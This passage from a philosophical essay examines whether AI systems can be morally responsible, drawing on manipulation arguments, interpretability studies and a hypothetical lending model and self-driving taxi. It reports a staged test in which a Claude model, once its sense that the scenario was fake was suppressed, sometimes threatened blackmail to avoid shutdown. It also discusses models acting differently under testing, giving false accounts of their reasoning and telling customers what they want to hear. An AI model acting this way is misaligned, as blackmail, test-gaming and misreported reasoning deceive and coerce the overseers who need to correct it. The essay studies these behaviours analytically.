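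McKenna offers examples that support the opposite judgment. One is a woman whose parent died slowly during her childhood while undergoing the brutal chemotherapy of the time. The experience taught her to live fully and waste nothing. She had no more choice about this than Plum had about his training, yet she regards it as a source of her freedom, and most people would hold her responsible for how she lives. Pereboom admits that disagreeing with them counts against his view. McKenna adds that people learned to use the concept of responsibility in ordinary life, so their judgments about remote-controlled professors are less reliable. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom denies that judgments about ordinary cases deserve more weight, but he also says that a compatibilist who is unpersuaded by his argument is not irrational.

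### Fischer's distinction between design and direct control

Fischer gives a soft-line reply. According to Pereboom, Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible after early programming, much as people could be responsible if God had determined their whole lives at creation, as Leibniz believed. But on Fischer's view, Plum is not responsible if the neuroscientists control him directly, because then the process that leads to his decision is not his own.

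In the version of the case in Pereboom's 2001 book, the neuroscientists produced each of Plum's mental states, moment by moment. Several critics doubted that Plum was an agent at all, which was a strong objection. The later version, in which the neuroscientists press a button once, is meant to answer it. Pereboom compares the effect of the button to everyday influences. A bad smell can make people judge others more harshly, and someone may behave badly after hearing that the home team lost, but nobody concludes that their reasoning has stopped being their own.

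In Pereboom's example, it takes 15 units of added selfishness to make Plum decide to kill White, and the neuroscientists add exactly 15. If Plum had just heard about a pay rise, it would have taken 16, and he would have spared her. His selfishness was therefore not irresistible, and he even seems to have guidance control. Eddy Nahmias suggested that readers excuse Plum because they assume the neuroscientists would have added more if 15 units had not been enough. Pereboom replies by stipulating that their equipment cannot produce more than 15.

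But the comparison with everyday influences creates a new difficulty. When a man is cruel to a waiter because his football team lost, we usually still blame him. If the button works in the same way, it is less obvious that Plum is innocent. Pereboom replies that the neuroscientists correctly calculated that 15 units would guarantee the murder. But in a deterministic world, the team's loss may equally have guaranteed the cruelty. The button case adds somebody who knew the outcome was guaranteed and took advantage of it, but Pereboom has said that such a person makes no difference.

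### Mele and the philosopher whose values changed overnight

Alfred Mele argues that responsibility depends partly on how an agent came to have its values. In his best-known example, which Hakli and Mäkelä apply to robots in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she has decided that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann and, after failing to persuade her, secretly hires brainwashers who replace her values with Ann's. When Beth thinks about her new life, she approves of it as wholeheartedly as Ann approves of hers.

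Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, even though their minds now work alike in every way that matters. His reason is that Beth's new values are compelled. A value is compelled if the agent's own psychology prevents her from getting rid of it and she did not arrange for this herself. If Beth had gone to a hypnotist to make her dislike of cigarettes permanent, that dislike would not count against her autonomy.

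An agent can have compelled values without having had any others first. Mele imagines a devil who creates someone with values that person cannot shed. He also imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs and values, but can shed any of them. She has no history, but none of her values are compelled. Mele says that scenarios like hers have made him cautious about which historical requirement to impose.

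This theory explains why Beth seems less free than Ann, but it is harder to use against Pereboom. He stipulates that Plum's selfish reasoning is the same after the programming, after the strict upbringing and in the ordinary world. If Plum can shed his selfishness in one of these cases, he can presumably shed it in the others. A historical theory that excuses only the programmed Plum would have to explain why programming takes away his responsibility when genes and parents do not.

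An example from Mele makes this look difficult. The goddess Diana assembles a human zygote atom by atom so that it will become a man, Ernie, who decides thirty years later to perform a certain act. Apart from its first moments, his life is like anyone else's. McKenna, who is usually more cautious, finds so little reason to excuse Ernie that he says compatibilists can state outright that Ernie is responsible.

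### Where a trained model belongs in the series

Pereboom's four cases are about a man, but we can extend them to the lending model that recommended a second loan to Omar. If the lender's filter had detected a warning forming inside the model and turned it into a recommendation, that would have been like pressing the button in Pereboom's first case. Training is more like the programming in his second case, because it gave the model its dispositions before any customer used it.

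Training also resembles a strict upbringing. The model's dispositions develop through examples and correction, without anyone writing them directly, and the process is over before the model could have objected. But a child has wants and a temperament of her own from early on, and she sometimes resists her parents. A network's parameters start out as random numbers, so the first round of training has nobody's wishes to override. It is therefore unlike what the dean did to Beth. Later training might be more like it, for instance if the lender bought a model that reliably warned people about bad loans and retrained it to recommend them.

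Where the lending model's values came from matters only if the model meets the conditions that Plum meets, including a general ability to govern oneself by moral reasons. The model recognised nine of the ten dangers in the engineers' tests but acted on only three, and nobody knows whether it wants anything. If it lacks Plum's abilities, that is enough to excuse it.

McKenna's reply also has less force for such a model. He makes it plausible that Plum is responsible by describing a man with a rich emotional life, and nobody can yet confidently describe the lending model that way. But his warning about unfamiliar cases applies to both sides. Someone who is certain that a machine cannot be responsible because people programmed it is also relying on a judgment about a case unlike those in ordinary life.

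### Hakli and Mäkelä on engineered attitudes

Most arguments against holding robots responsible name something that robots lack, such as emotions or consciousness. Engineers can always answer that they will build it into the next model. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, of the University of Helsinki, grant that engineers may one day succeed with every ability on the list. They argue that such a robot could still fail to be responsible because of how it came to have its abilities and values. Their argument uses Mele's theory:

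1. An agent is responsible for an action only if the attitudes behind it are authentically its own.
2. An attitude is not authentically an agent's own if the agent cannot shed it and did not arrange this itself.
3. Designers must give every robot at least one attitude of this kind, since without an objective it would do nothing, not even learn.
4. Therefore, robots are not responsible for actions rooted in those attitudes.

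Hakli and Mäkelä present this in their 2016 chapter as support for a common intuition, and say only that having all the right abilities may not be enough. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they conclude that robots cannot have the autonomy that moral responsibility requires, because they are products of engineering. They add that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either, even as members of a team with humans.

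The third premise relies on a doubtful picture of training. Hakli and Mäkelä's example of a built-in objective is the reward function in reinforcement learning, a formula that scores what the system does. They treat it as something the robot wants. But when a language model is trained this way, a separate program usually computes the scores and uses them to adjust the model's parameters. After training, the model can answer Omar without anything scoring the answer. It may have come to want high scores, or to want customers to borrow, or it may have acquired only a habit of recommending loans. The premise would have to be about whatever training left in the model. That version is still plausible, since a model that cannot change its own parameters has little means of removing what training left there.

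Even so, the argument does not apply to every robot or every action. Suppose a woman cannot help enjoying company, so she joins a card club, where she learns to cheat. Nobody would excuse her cheating on the grounds that she never chose to be sociable. Similarly, a robot might start with a fixed curiosity and later acquire a taste for deceiving people, which it could give up. Its deceptions would stem only remotely from its curiosity, as her cheating does from her sociability. Athena is also a problem for the 2019 conclusion, because on Mele's theory her values are not compelled even though she never acquired them for herself. If engineers could build a machine like her, its values would not be compelled either.

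Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, argues against Hakli and Mäkelä that every mainstream theory of responsibility allows designed agents to be responsible, although some theories make such agents much harder to design than others. In an earlier thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that to design an agent, someone must intentionally give it a function that explains much of what it does. A scientist who alters one gene to make a child resistant to cancer has not designed the child, because cancer resistance explains little of her behaviour. Diana arguably did design Ernie, at least if she planned everything he would do.

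### Courtenage on design as covert manipulation

Simon Courtenage, a computer scientist at the University of Westminster, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (2023), he distinguishes limiting what someone can do from controlling what they want. Suppose a schemer secretly makes sure that a man can only choose between ways of hurting his neighbour. The man may still be responsible if he wants to hurt the neighbour anyway, but he is not responsible if the schemer alters his mind so that he cannot conceive of doing anything else. Courtenage thinks designing a machine is like altering the man's mind, because the design supplies the beliefs and desires on which the machine bases its choices.

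Companies are also artificial and designed, but Courtenage thinks they can be responsible because of their members. A company's directors can change its policies based on values that did not come from its founding documents. He thinks a machine has no will outside its design because it does not consist of people, even though it has users and supervisors.

Courtenage considers whether chance or self-modification could free a machine from its design. He rejects chance because the designers decided when the machine would follow a random draw and which options it would draw from. He rejects self-modification because a machine that rewrites its own code has to judge the changes by standards from its original design.

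Courtenage takes a third possibility more seriously. Engineers might build a robot with only the general aim of making people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how from happy people. Courtenage accepts that the influence of such a design might be weak enough for the robot to be responsible. He compares this with Michael Garnett's argument that people can be free enough despite the influence of others, such as teachers. He admits he cannot say where the threshold lies.

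Developers with a general aim can still have a strong influence, though. The lending model's developers may have asked only that it be helpful, which is about as vague as asking it to make people happy. But training adjusted its parameters an enormous number of times, and it had no friends or rival teachers to offer it a different view. A strict father with a single specific ambition for his son may leave the boy freer than that, if the boy also goes to school and reads novels. Courtenage's threshold would have to account for how thoroughly the makers shaped the agent as well as how precisely they described what they wanted.

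### Three ways to produce the same bad advice

Defenders of machine responsibility can reply that nobody chose a trained model's values one by one. Whether this reply helps depends on how the model came to give its advice. Three systems with quite different histories could each have given Omar the same recommendation to borrow.

A programmer might have written a rule that the system must recommend a loan to any customer who asks about one. The system would then recommend the loan whatever Omar said about his rent. Its failure to respond to any of his reasons is enough to excuse it, regardless of the programmer's control over it.

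Alternatively, the lender might have trained a language model on practice conversations, giving higher scores to answers that led more customers to borrow. Nobody would have written a rule or decided what the model would say to a man in Omar's position, but the lender would still have got the loan-promoting model it wanted. This training is close to Plum's early programming, even though rewarding good answers looks more like bringing up a child.

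Or the developers might have wanted only a friendly model. They rewarded answers that customers liked, and customers who ask about a loan generally like to hear yes. The model learned to agree with customers, so it agreed with Omar. Nobody intended it to promote loans, and the developers might have been horrified to learn that it did.

Courtenage's argument is weakest for the friendly model. A manipulator gives someone a desire for a purpose, but this model's readiness to recommend ruinous loans served nobody's purpose. Courtenage could answer that the desire came from the design, since the design determined how the model would learn. But then "design" would mean little more than the causes that made the agent what it is. Every agent has such causes, so the comparison with manipulation would add nothing to the old worry about determinism.

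Pereboom's argument does not depend on anyone's intentions, as the accidental machine was meant to show. Hakli and Mäkelä also say that a compelled attitude need not come from another agent, and that it makes no difference whether a robot learns its behaviour or follows a program. On both views, the friendly model has the same excuse as the one the lender trained to sell.

The history does affect which people are to blame. The programmer and the lender both meant customers to borrow, whereas the friendly model's developers were careless at worst. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* describes how programmers are often surprised by what their systems do after learning, so it can seem that nobody had the knowledge and control needed to be responsible. But the lack of a guilty developer has no bearing on whether the model is to blame, just as lightning that burns down a house is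 not guilty merely because there is no other culprit.

### Whether the argument applies to people too

Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate the objection that people don't choose the values they start with either. They accept that genes, upbringing and circumstances may determine a person's character, but they say that what matters is the kind of determination. Their example is a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he grows uneasy, gives up nearly everything he believed in, and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that we can even imagine a robot doing this.

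The son was able to shed his father's values, but he didn't choose them, just as a robot doesn't choose its objective. Another son of the same father might never feel uneasy about those values and might be psychologically unable to shed them. If a robot is excused because it cannot shed its objective, then this son should be excused too. Hakli and Mäkelä cannot object that his values came from an ordinary childhood rather than an engineer, since they say that the source of a compelled attitude need not be an agent.

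Courtenage's reply about self-modification has the same problem. He says that a machine judges any change to itself by standards that came from its original design. But the mercenary also had to judge his life by some standard, perhaps a dislike of suffering he had felt since he was small. If he did not choose that standard either, his conversion depended on something that others or nature gave him. Courtenage exempts companies by assuming that human beings have a will free of any design. If agents are not responsible when their standards were given to them, then the directors are not responsible, and neither is their company.

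Pereboom would accept that result. His grounds for excusing the lending model would also excuse the developers who trained it if determinism is true, so they give no reason to treat machines as a special case.

Arguments that single out machines need a difference between machines and people, and the best candidate is that many people can revise their values while most present models cannot. This is a difference of degree, and it could change. A model that tracked what happened to its customers, found that many of them were ruined, and retrained itself to warn them would be doing something like what the mercenary did. A person whose captors had controlled every influence on him since birth might be no better off than a model with fixed parameters. So Mele's theory gives us a reason to excuse many current systems, but the reason is that they cannot revise their values, which might also be true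 of a person.

### What remains if nobody deserves blame

Pereboom's argument is about basic desert, so it does not rule out answerability. Caruso explains that we ask a wrongdoer for his reasons so that he will recognise a bad disposition and try to change it. Plum's early programming would be no reason to stop asking him, or to let him near other potential victims. Some philosophers also think that ruthlessness counts against an agent however the agent came to be ruthless, which bears on the self-driving taxi discussed below.

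Hakli and Mäkelä, like Courtenage, deny that machines can be fit for moral responsibility, and they do not limit this denial to basic desert. But even if they are right that the lending model cannot be blamed for its values, the lender can still take it out of service to protect customers, or correct it and test whether its advice has improved. These measures do not depend on whether the model chose its values or could have shed them.

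The system's history is still useful for deciding how to correct it. If the advice came from a programmer's rule, deleting the rule will probably be enough. If the lender rewarded the model for selling loans, the lender will have to change what it rewards and retrain the model. The friendly model is the hardest to correct, because its bad advice came from a general habit of agreeing with people. Even after engineers teach it to warn customers about loans, it may still agree with people who want to skip their medication.

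## A language model that misdescribes how it did a sum

Before engineers can correct the lending model, they need to know why it recommended the loan. Asking the model is the easiest way to find out, but language models can give fluent, mistaken accounts of how they reached an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an example involving a simple sum.

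Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Children learn this method at school. When the researchers looked inside the model, they found that it had used a different one.

### How the researchers traced the sum

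The model worked along two routes at once. One estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a total near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using a kind of memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers found no step on either route that carries a 1.

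Lindsey and colleagues could not read this directly from the network. Its basic units, called neurons, each produce one number, and many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. They therefore trained a second network to imitate the first using 30 million simpler units, called features, few of which are active at once. They labelled each feature by looking at what activates it. For the addition features, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which sums activated each feature.

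They then drew a diagram of how the features had influenced one another to produce 95. The diagram describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers changed the original model's activity and watched what happened to its answers. One test involved the feature for 6 plus 9, which is also active when the model completes certain academic citations. For example, the model predicts that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as the labels implied.

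### What the tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model produced the answer 95, but not how it produced the sentence about carrying. They confirmed that the model used the same features in the conversation where it gave the explanation, so the explanation misdescribes how it did that sum. It is less certain why the model gave this explanation. They suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do sums as training adjusted its parameters. That is plausible, but they would have to trace the explanation too to confirm it.

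The method gave the researchers a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The second network imitates the first imperfectly, and nobody can interpret the part it fails to reproduce. The method also doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw information from. The researchers may have missed a step resembling carrying, although the two routes they found already account for the answer.

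Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that methods for interpreting networks can produce plausible explanations even for a network whose parameters are still random. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to find social emotions in a dead salmon. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives. The *Polymer* experiment partly does this, because a wrongly labelled feature would be unlikely to produce exactly 1998.

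### Whether people would pass the same test

People also misdescribe how they make decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

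Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour using shared ideas about what usually causes such behaviour. If so, a shopper's account of her choice may be no better than an onlooker's guess. Lindsey and colleagues similarly suggest that Claude took its account of addition from what people usually write.

Many adults would describe how they did the sum more accurately than Claude, because they actually carry the 1 and can remember doing it. They would have more trouble explaining how they knew that 6 plus 9 is 15. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about what they are attending to, feeling or planning, but thought people were much less reliable about the processes that connect these things to what they do.

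A person who is wrong about why she chose some stockings can still answer for other things. Nora knew that she had a train to catch when she clicked past the warning, and she can say so. One false explanation therefore can't show that a language model is unable to answer for anything it does. The more important question is whether the model can reliably report any of its internal states.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

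Conversation is a poor test of whether a model can report its own internal states, because the model can copy the way people talk about their thoughts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic therefore put a known state into a model and checked whether the model reported it.

To find the pattern of activity that represents a concept, the researchers recorded a model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about a particular word, and subtracted its average activity for other words. They then told the model that they might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activity and asked whether it noticed anything. With the most effective settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one.

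A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing an injected thought before it mentioned the concept, so it could not have inferred the thought from its own words. The researchers also injected the patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. It did not start answering yes, so the injections weren't just making it more likely to say yes to anything. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection rates with no false alarms across varied prompts. They conclude that the later stages of training largely bring out the ability.

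A success rate of 20% under the best conditions is low, and even a successful report may be partly invented. In one example, Opus 4.1 correctly associated an injected pattern with shouting but added that the pattern seemed overly intense. The researchers have no evidence that this added detail matched anything inside the model.

Another of Anthropic's experiments is more worrying for anyone who wants a model to account for what it did. The researchers asked a model for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the answer themselves, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When they asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident. They then repeated the test, but injected the concept of bread into the model's activity at a point before the answer. In many cases the model now accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a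 reason for choosing it.

### What a model can report

The injection experiments concern states that researchers created, but Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) described a set of states that arise in Claude on their own and that it can report. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once (Dehaene and Naccache 2026). According to the theory, people can put such information into words because the broadcast reaches the systems that produce speech.

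The researchers looked for internal patterns that make Claude more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper, gives the central calculation as:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the model's internal state at layer ℓ when it is processing word t, and h_final,t′ is its state at the last layer for the same word or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first state would alter the second. E averages this over many words in a thousand passages, which picks out states that generally prepare the model to say a word rather than states that happen to lead to it in one passage. Researchers apply J_ℓ to a state to get a ranked list of words.

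When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared in this list before Claude named it. They replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, and Claude answered that it had been thinking of rugby. When they gave Claude an unfinished sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Claude's report about the sport therefore depended on the state it described, and Claude also used states of the same kind in its reasoning.

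Most of what Claude does bypasses these states, which account for less than a tenth of its internal activity. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish. Like its Spanish grammar, Claude's two routes for adding 36 and 59 are probably skills that it has but cannot describe. But in a calculation with several steps, such as 3² − 2, the list did contain the intermediate result, nine.

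### Neurons that are easier to read

Researchers used stand-in networks partly because they thought individual neurons were too tangled to understand. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimates that in one open language model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. An apparent jumble is often one idea that has branched out. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

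Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, but other researchers have since tested parts of it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in another model. A second model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that a neuron responds to from random text, with 95% accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

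In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced a model's calculations through its own neurons. This could remove one weakness of the addition study, which relied on a second network that might imitate the model badly.

Critics doubt how far this is true. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or part of a word. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In one family, the largest model needs about twenty times as many as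 the smallest.

Knowing what each neuron represents would not be enough to explain a decision. The features that added 36 and 59 have simple labels, but we can understand the method only by seeing how they work together. A recommendation to borrow at 90% interest may depend on thousands of parts that are just as easy to label.

### Opacity, freedom and the makers' control

A system is not free merely because nobody can explain what it does. Spinoza thought that people mistakenly believe they are free because they know what they do but not what causes them to do it. Claude 3.5 Haiku was adding numbers by the same two routes before anyone traced them. If opacity had made it free, it would have become less free when researchers traced those routes, even though nothing in the model had changed.

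Findings about a system's internal workings can still affect whether List would call it free, since he looks for good explanatory reasons to view it as an agent with goals. A trace might weaken those reasons by showing that a simple habit produced what looked like a choice, or strengthen them by revealing goals and beliefs that guide what the system does.

Opacity weakens the makers' control because they cannot easily correct a fault they can't find. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who only read what a model writes will therefore miss more. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neurons can help an auditor discover behaviour that someone has trained into a model and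 hidden. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making models forget dangerous knowledge seem only to hide it.

None of this gives the model more control. When a lorry's brakes fail, the driver loses control of it, but the lorry does not gain control of itself. If the makers cannot foresee what a model will do, there may be a gap in human responsibility (see the discussion of autonomous weapons below). But the lender still chose to advise people like Omar with a model it could not inspect.

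### What tests and traces show about reasons

The addition study shows that a model can respond to reasons while misdescribing how it does so. The model's two routes respond well to the numbers, so if the second number were 58, they should lead to 94. Its false account of carrying is not evidence against this responsiveness. Conversely, an excellent explanation of debt from the lending model would be only weak evidence that Omar's debts affected its advice to him.

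Behavioural tests, like the engineers' ten versions of Omar's question, provide better evidence, but a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic describes a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. The model never attempted blackmail, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared among its internal states. When researchers suppressed those states, it sometimes threatened to expose the affair. The original test had shown how the model behaves when it represents the situation as fake, but the testers wanted to know how it would behave in a real one.

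Examining the lending model's internal activity can also help engineers tell whether it missed a danger or recognised it but did not act on it. They need to know this to apply Fischer and Ravizza's grades of reasons-responsiveness. Anthropic found that when a user described taking a dose of medicine without realising it was dangerous, the words "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared inside Claude while it was still reading the message. If similar words appeared while the lending model read Omar's message, and it recommended the loan anyway, it would probably have recognised the danger without acting on it. To check that the words didn't merely reflect the topic, engineers could strengthen the internal pattern behind them and see whether the model began to warn him.

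A trace shows what produced one answer, but reasons-responsiveness concerns what the model would do in many situations, so tracing works best when combined with tests of the model's behavior. Suppose a trace suggests that the lending model's three warnings came from the word "eviction". Engineers could then test the model with one customer who describes being evicted without using the word, and another who mentions a film about an eviction. If the model gives a warning only in the second case, it was responding to the word. If it handles both cases correctly, the trace probably missed something.

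### Tigard's case for holding machines responsible

Daniel Tigard, a philosopher then at the Technical University of Munich, argues in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) that people can hold AI systems responsible in some ways. He draws on Gary Watson and David Shoemaker, who distinguish several kinds of responsibility. He concentrates on how people hold others responsible and where they direct these practices, and does not try to show that machines are agents in the way people are. He notes that people fine companies, although a company is unlikely to respond as a guilty person would. He concedes that the responsibility we ascribe to machines will differ from the robust responsibility we ascribe to people.

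Under this approach, holding a system answerable would mean demanding its reasons and correcting it if they are bad. The addition study shows how that could go wrong. Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku had answered 85 and explained that it forgot to carry the 1. A teacher who believed this would set it exercises in carrying. But 85 has the right last digit and is too small, so the fault would more likely lie in the route that estimates the total.

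Claude's account of carrying partly answers the question, because it gives a sound reason to believe that 36 plus 59 is 95, but it was not the reason Claude arrived at 95. This makes little difference in arithmetic, where anyone can check the result, but it matters more to Omar. If he asked why he should take the loan, the lending model might reply that one debt is easier to manage than two, when it had actually recommended the loan only because it tends to agree with customers. Even if he proved the stated reason wrong, the model would still give the next customer the same advice.

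When the professor asks Nora for her reasons, he expects her to say what moved her and hopes a good objection will change what she does next time. People often fail to meet the first expectation, as the shoppers did, and a model can sometimes meet it, as Claude did when its report changed with the switch from soccer to rugby. But a model may also accept a word that others chose for it and invent a reason, so people who question it need an independent check on its answers, which engineers could provide from a trace. If the engineers had to supply all the reasons, though, they would be explaining the model's conduct, and the model would not be answering for it.

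Developers may be able to strengthen the connection between what a model says about its reasons and what it does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The principles it learned to state also improved its behaviour when it was not interrupted, although the researchers had not trained that behaviour directly. After the training, words such as "honest" appeared among the model's internal states in those situations, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed them.

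## A self-driving taxi that runs a man over for profit

A machine that cannot explain its own conduct might still do something that reflects badly on it. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) argues that some AI systems already do this or soon will, using two taxis as examples.

Travis drives a taxi and cares only about profit. He has learned that obeying traffic rules usually pays, but that breaking them can pay better when nobody is watching. One night he finds a man lying in a lane too narrow to drive round him. Stopping or turning back would lose him time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is about, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi that has the same goal and has learned the same things about traffic rules. It detects a man in the lane, registers that its passengers aren't looking, calculates that hitting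 him is the most profitable option, and runs him over.

Most people would call Travis ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber is literally blameworthy too, in the attributability sense, which means that the killing shows something bad about Tesber. They do not claim that Tesber deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation, and they allow that its designers may also be to blame.

### The argument from a missing desire

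On this account, Tesber is blameworthy because the killing expresses a lack of good will. Some philosophers explain an agent's quality of will by its emotions or moral judgments, but Altehenger and colleagues do not want to assume that machines have either. They use Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory, which explains quality of will by intrinsic desires, or desires for things for their own sake.

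The argument is:

1. An agent is blameworthy for an act if its lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good explains the act.
2. Tesber can have intrinsic desires.
3. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people.
4. The lack of this desire explains why Tesber ran the man over.
5. Therefore, Tesber is blameworthy for running the man over.

The first premise is half of Arpaly and Schroeder's principle. The other half covers agents who want something bad for its own sake, such as a combat drone that wants only to kill. In both halves, the explanation has to show why the act made sense given what the agent wanted. A falling rock also lacks a desire to avoid killing people, but it isn't blameworthy, because it has no desires that its fall could serve.

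An agent might want to do whatever is right, or it might want some part of what is right, such as telling the truth or not killing. On the road, Tesber wants only profit, so it has neither kind of desire.

The fourth premise is harder to establish, because it is not obvious when an absence explains something. Crops may fail because the rains did not come. They would also have survived if aliens had given them eternal life, but nobody would explain a bad harvest by the aliens' failure to do that. Arpaly and Schroeder answer that an absence explains an event only if the missing thing would have made a difference in nearby possible worlds, meaning ways things could easily have gone. The rains could easily have come. Altehenger and colleagues say that Tesber could likewise have been given a desire to avoid killing by its designers, or have learned one, and would then have spared the man.

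The same theory allows for praise. Altehenger and colleagues imagine a healthcare robot that wants to relieve suffering for its own sake. If this desire explains how it treats its patients, the robot shows good will, which they call partial because relieving suffering is only part of doing right.

### Whether Tesber wants profit

The second premise depends on what a desire is. On the standard functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Tesber is disposed to do whatever it represents as most profitable. If these representations were not beliefs because Tesber cannot put them into words, babies and most animals would have no beliefs either. On a related theory, a desire is a state whose function is to cause such behaviour. Evolution and learning give human desires their functions, and Altehenger and colleagues argue that a designer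 can do the same for a machine's states.

Arpaly and Schroeder hold a reward theory of desire. Suppose a man learning to dance steps back at the right moment, and his partner smiles. Her smile triggers a signal in his brain that makes him more likely to take the same step next time. On this theory, he intrinsically desires that people smile at him because his brain learns from smiles in this way. If Tesber's software strengthens whatever led to a profitable trip, Tesber desires profit in the same sense.

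On the fourth theory, a desire is a disposition to have certain feelings. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies defends a version on which desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when imagining it. Altehenger and colleagues reply that nobody yet knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so we cannot rule out that a machine has them. This is true, but it gives us no reason to think that Tesber has those properties.

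Some philosophers instead explain pleasure in terms of desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes Schroeder's proposal that pleasure is the representation of an increase in desire satisfaction. A language agent might then feel pleasure if its developers made it assess, after each action, how much closer it had come to its goals. But the proposal assumes that the agent already has desires, so it doesn't help someone who thinks that desires consist of feelings.

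### Problems with treating reward as desire

Warren Quinn's Radioman is a well-known counterexample to the functionalist theory. Radioman turns on every radio he comes across, although he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He is disposed to turn radios on but does not seem to want them on. Tesber might likewise be disposed to pursue profit without wanting it. The reward theory avoids this problem because, on that theory, a disposition to act is not enough for a desire unless a learning system treats the result as a reward.

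However, that makes Tesber's desires depend on whether it is still learning. Suppose the taxi company switches off the learning software before putting Tesber on the road. Tesber would drive exactly as before, but without a reward system it would no longer desire profit. Yet running the man over would seem just as ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining that Tesber learns from its results, but some machines stop learning once they are in use.

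*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) raises a different problem. A reward system calculates both how much reward it is receiving and how much it expects. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with what the system treats as a reward when it arrives, whereas Pober identifies them with what the system expects to be rewarding. In Pober's example, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs but loves them when she tries them. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she wanted them all along.

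This affects whether Tesber is blameworthy. Suppose its designers included a severe penalty for killing anyone, but Tesber has never killed anyone and has not learned to expect the penalty. It runs the man over and then receives the penalty. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Tesber seems to have had a desire to avoid killing, so the lack of one cannot explain what it did. It failed to foresee the penalty. On Pober's theory, Tesber had no such desire beforehand, so the argument for blaming it still applies. Pober's theory seems better here, since the penalty played no part in what Tesber did.

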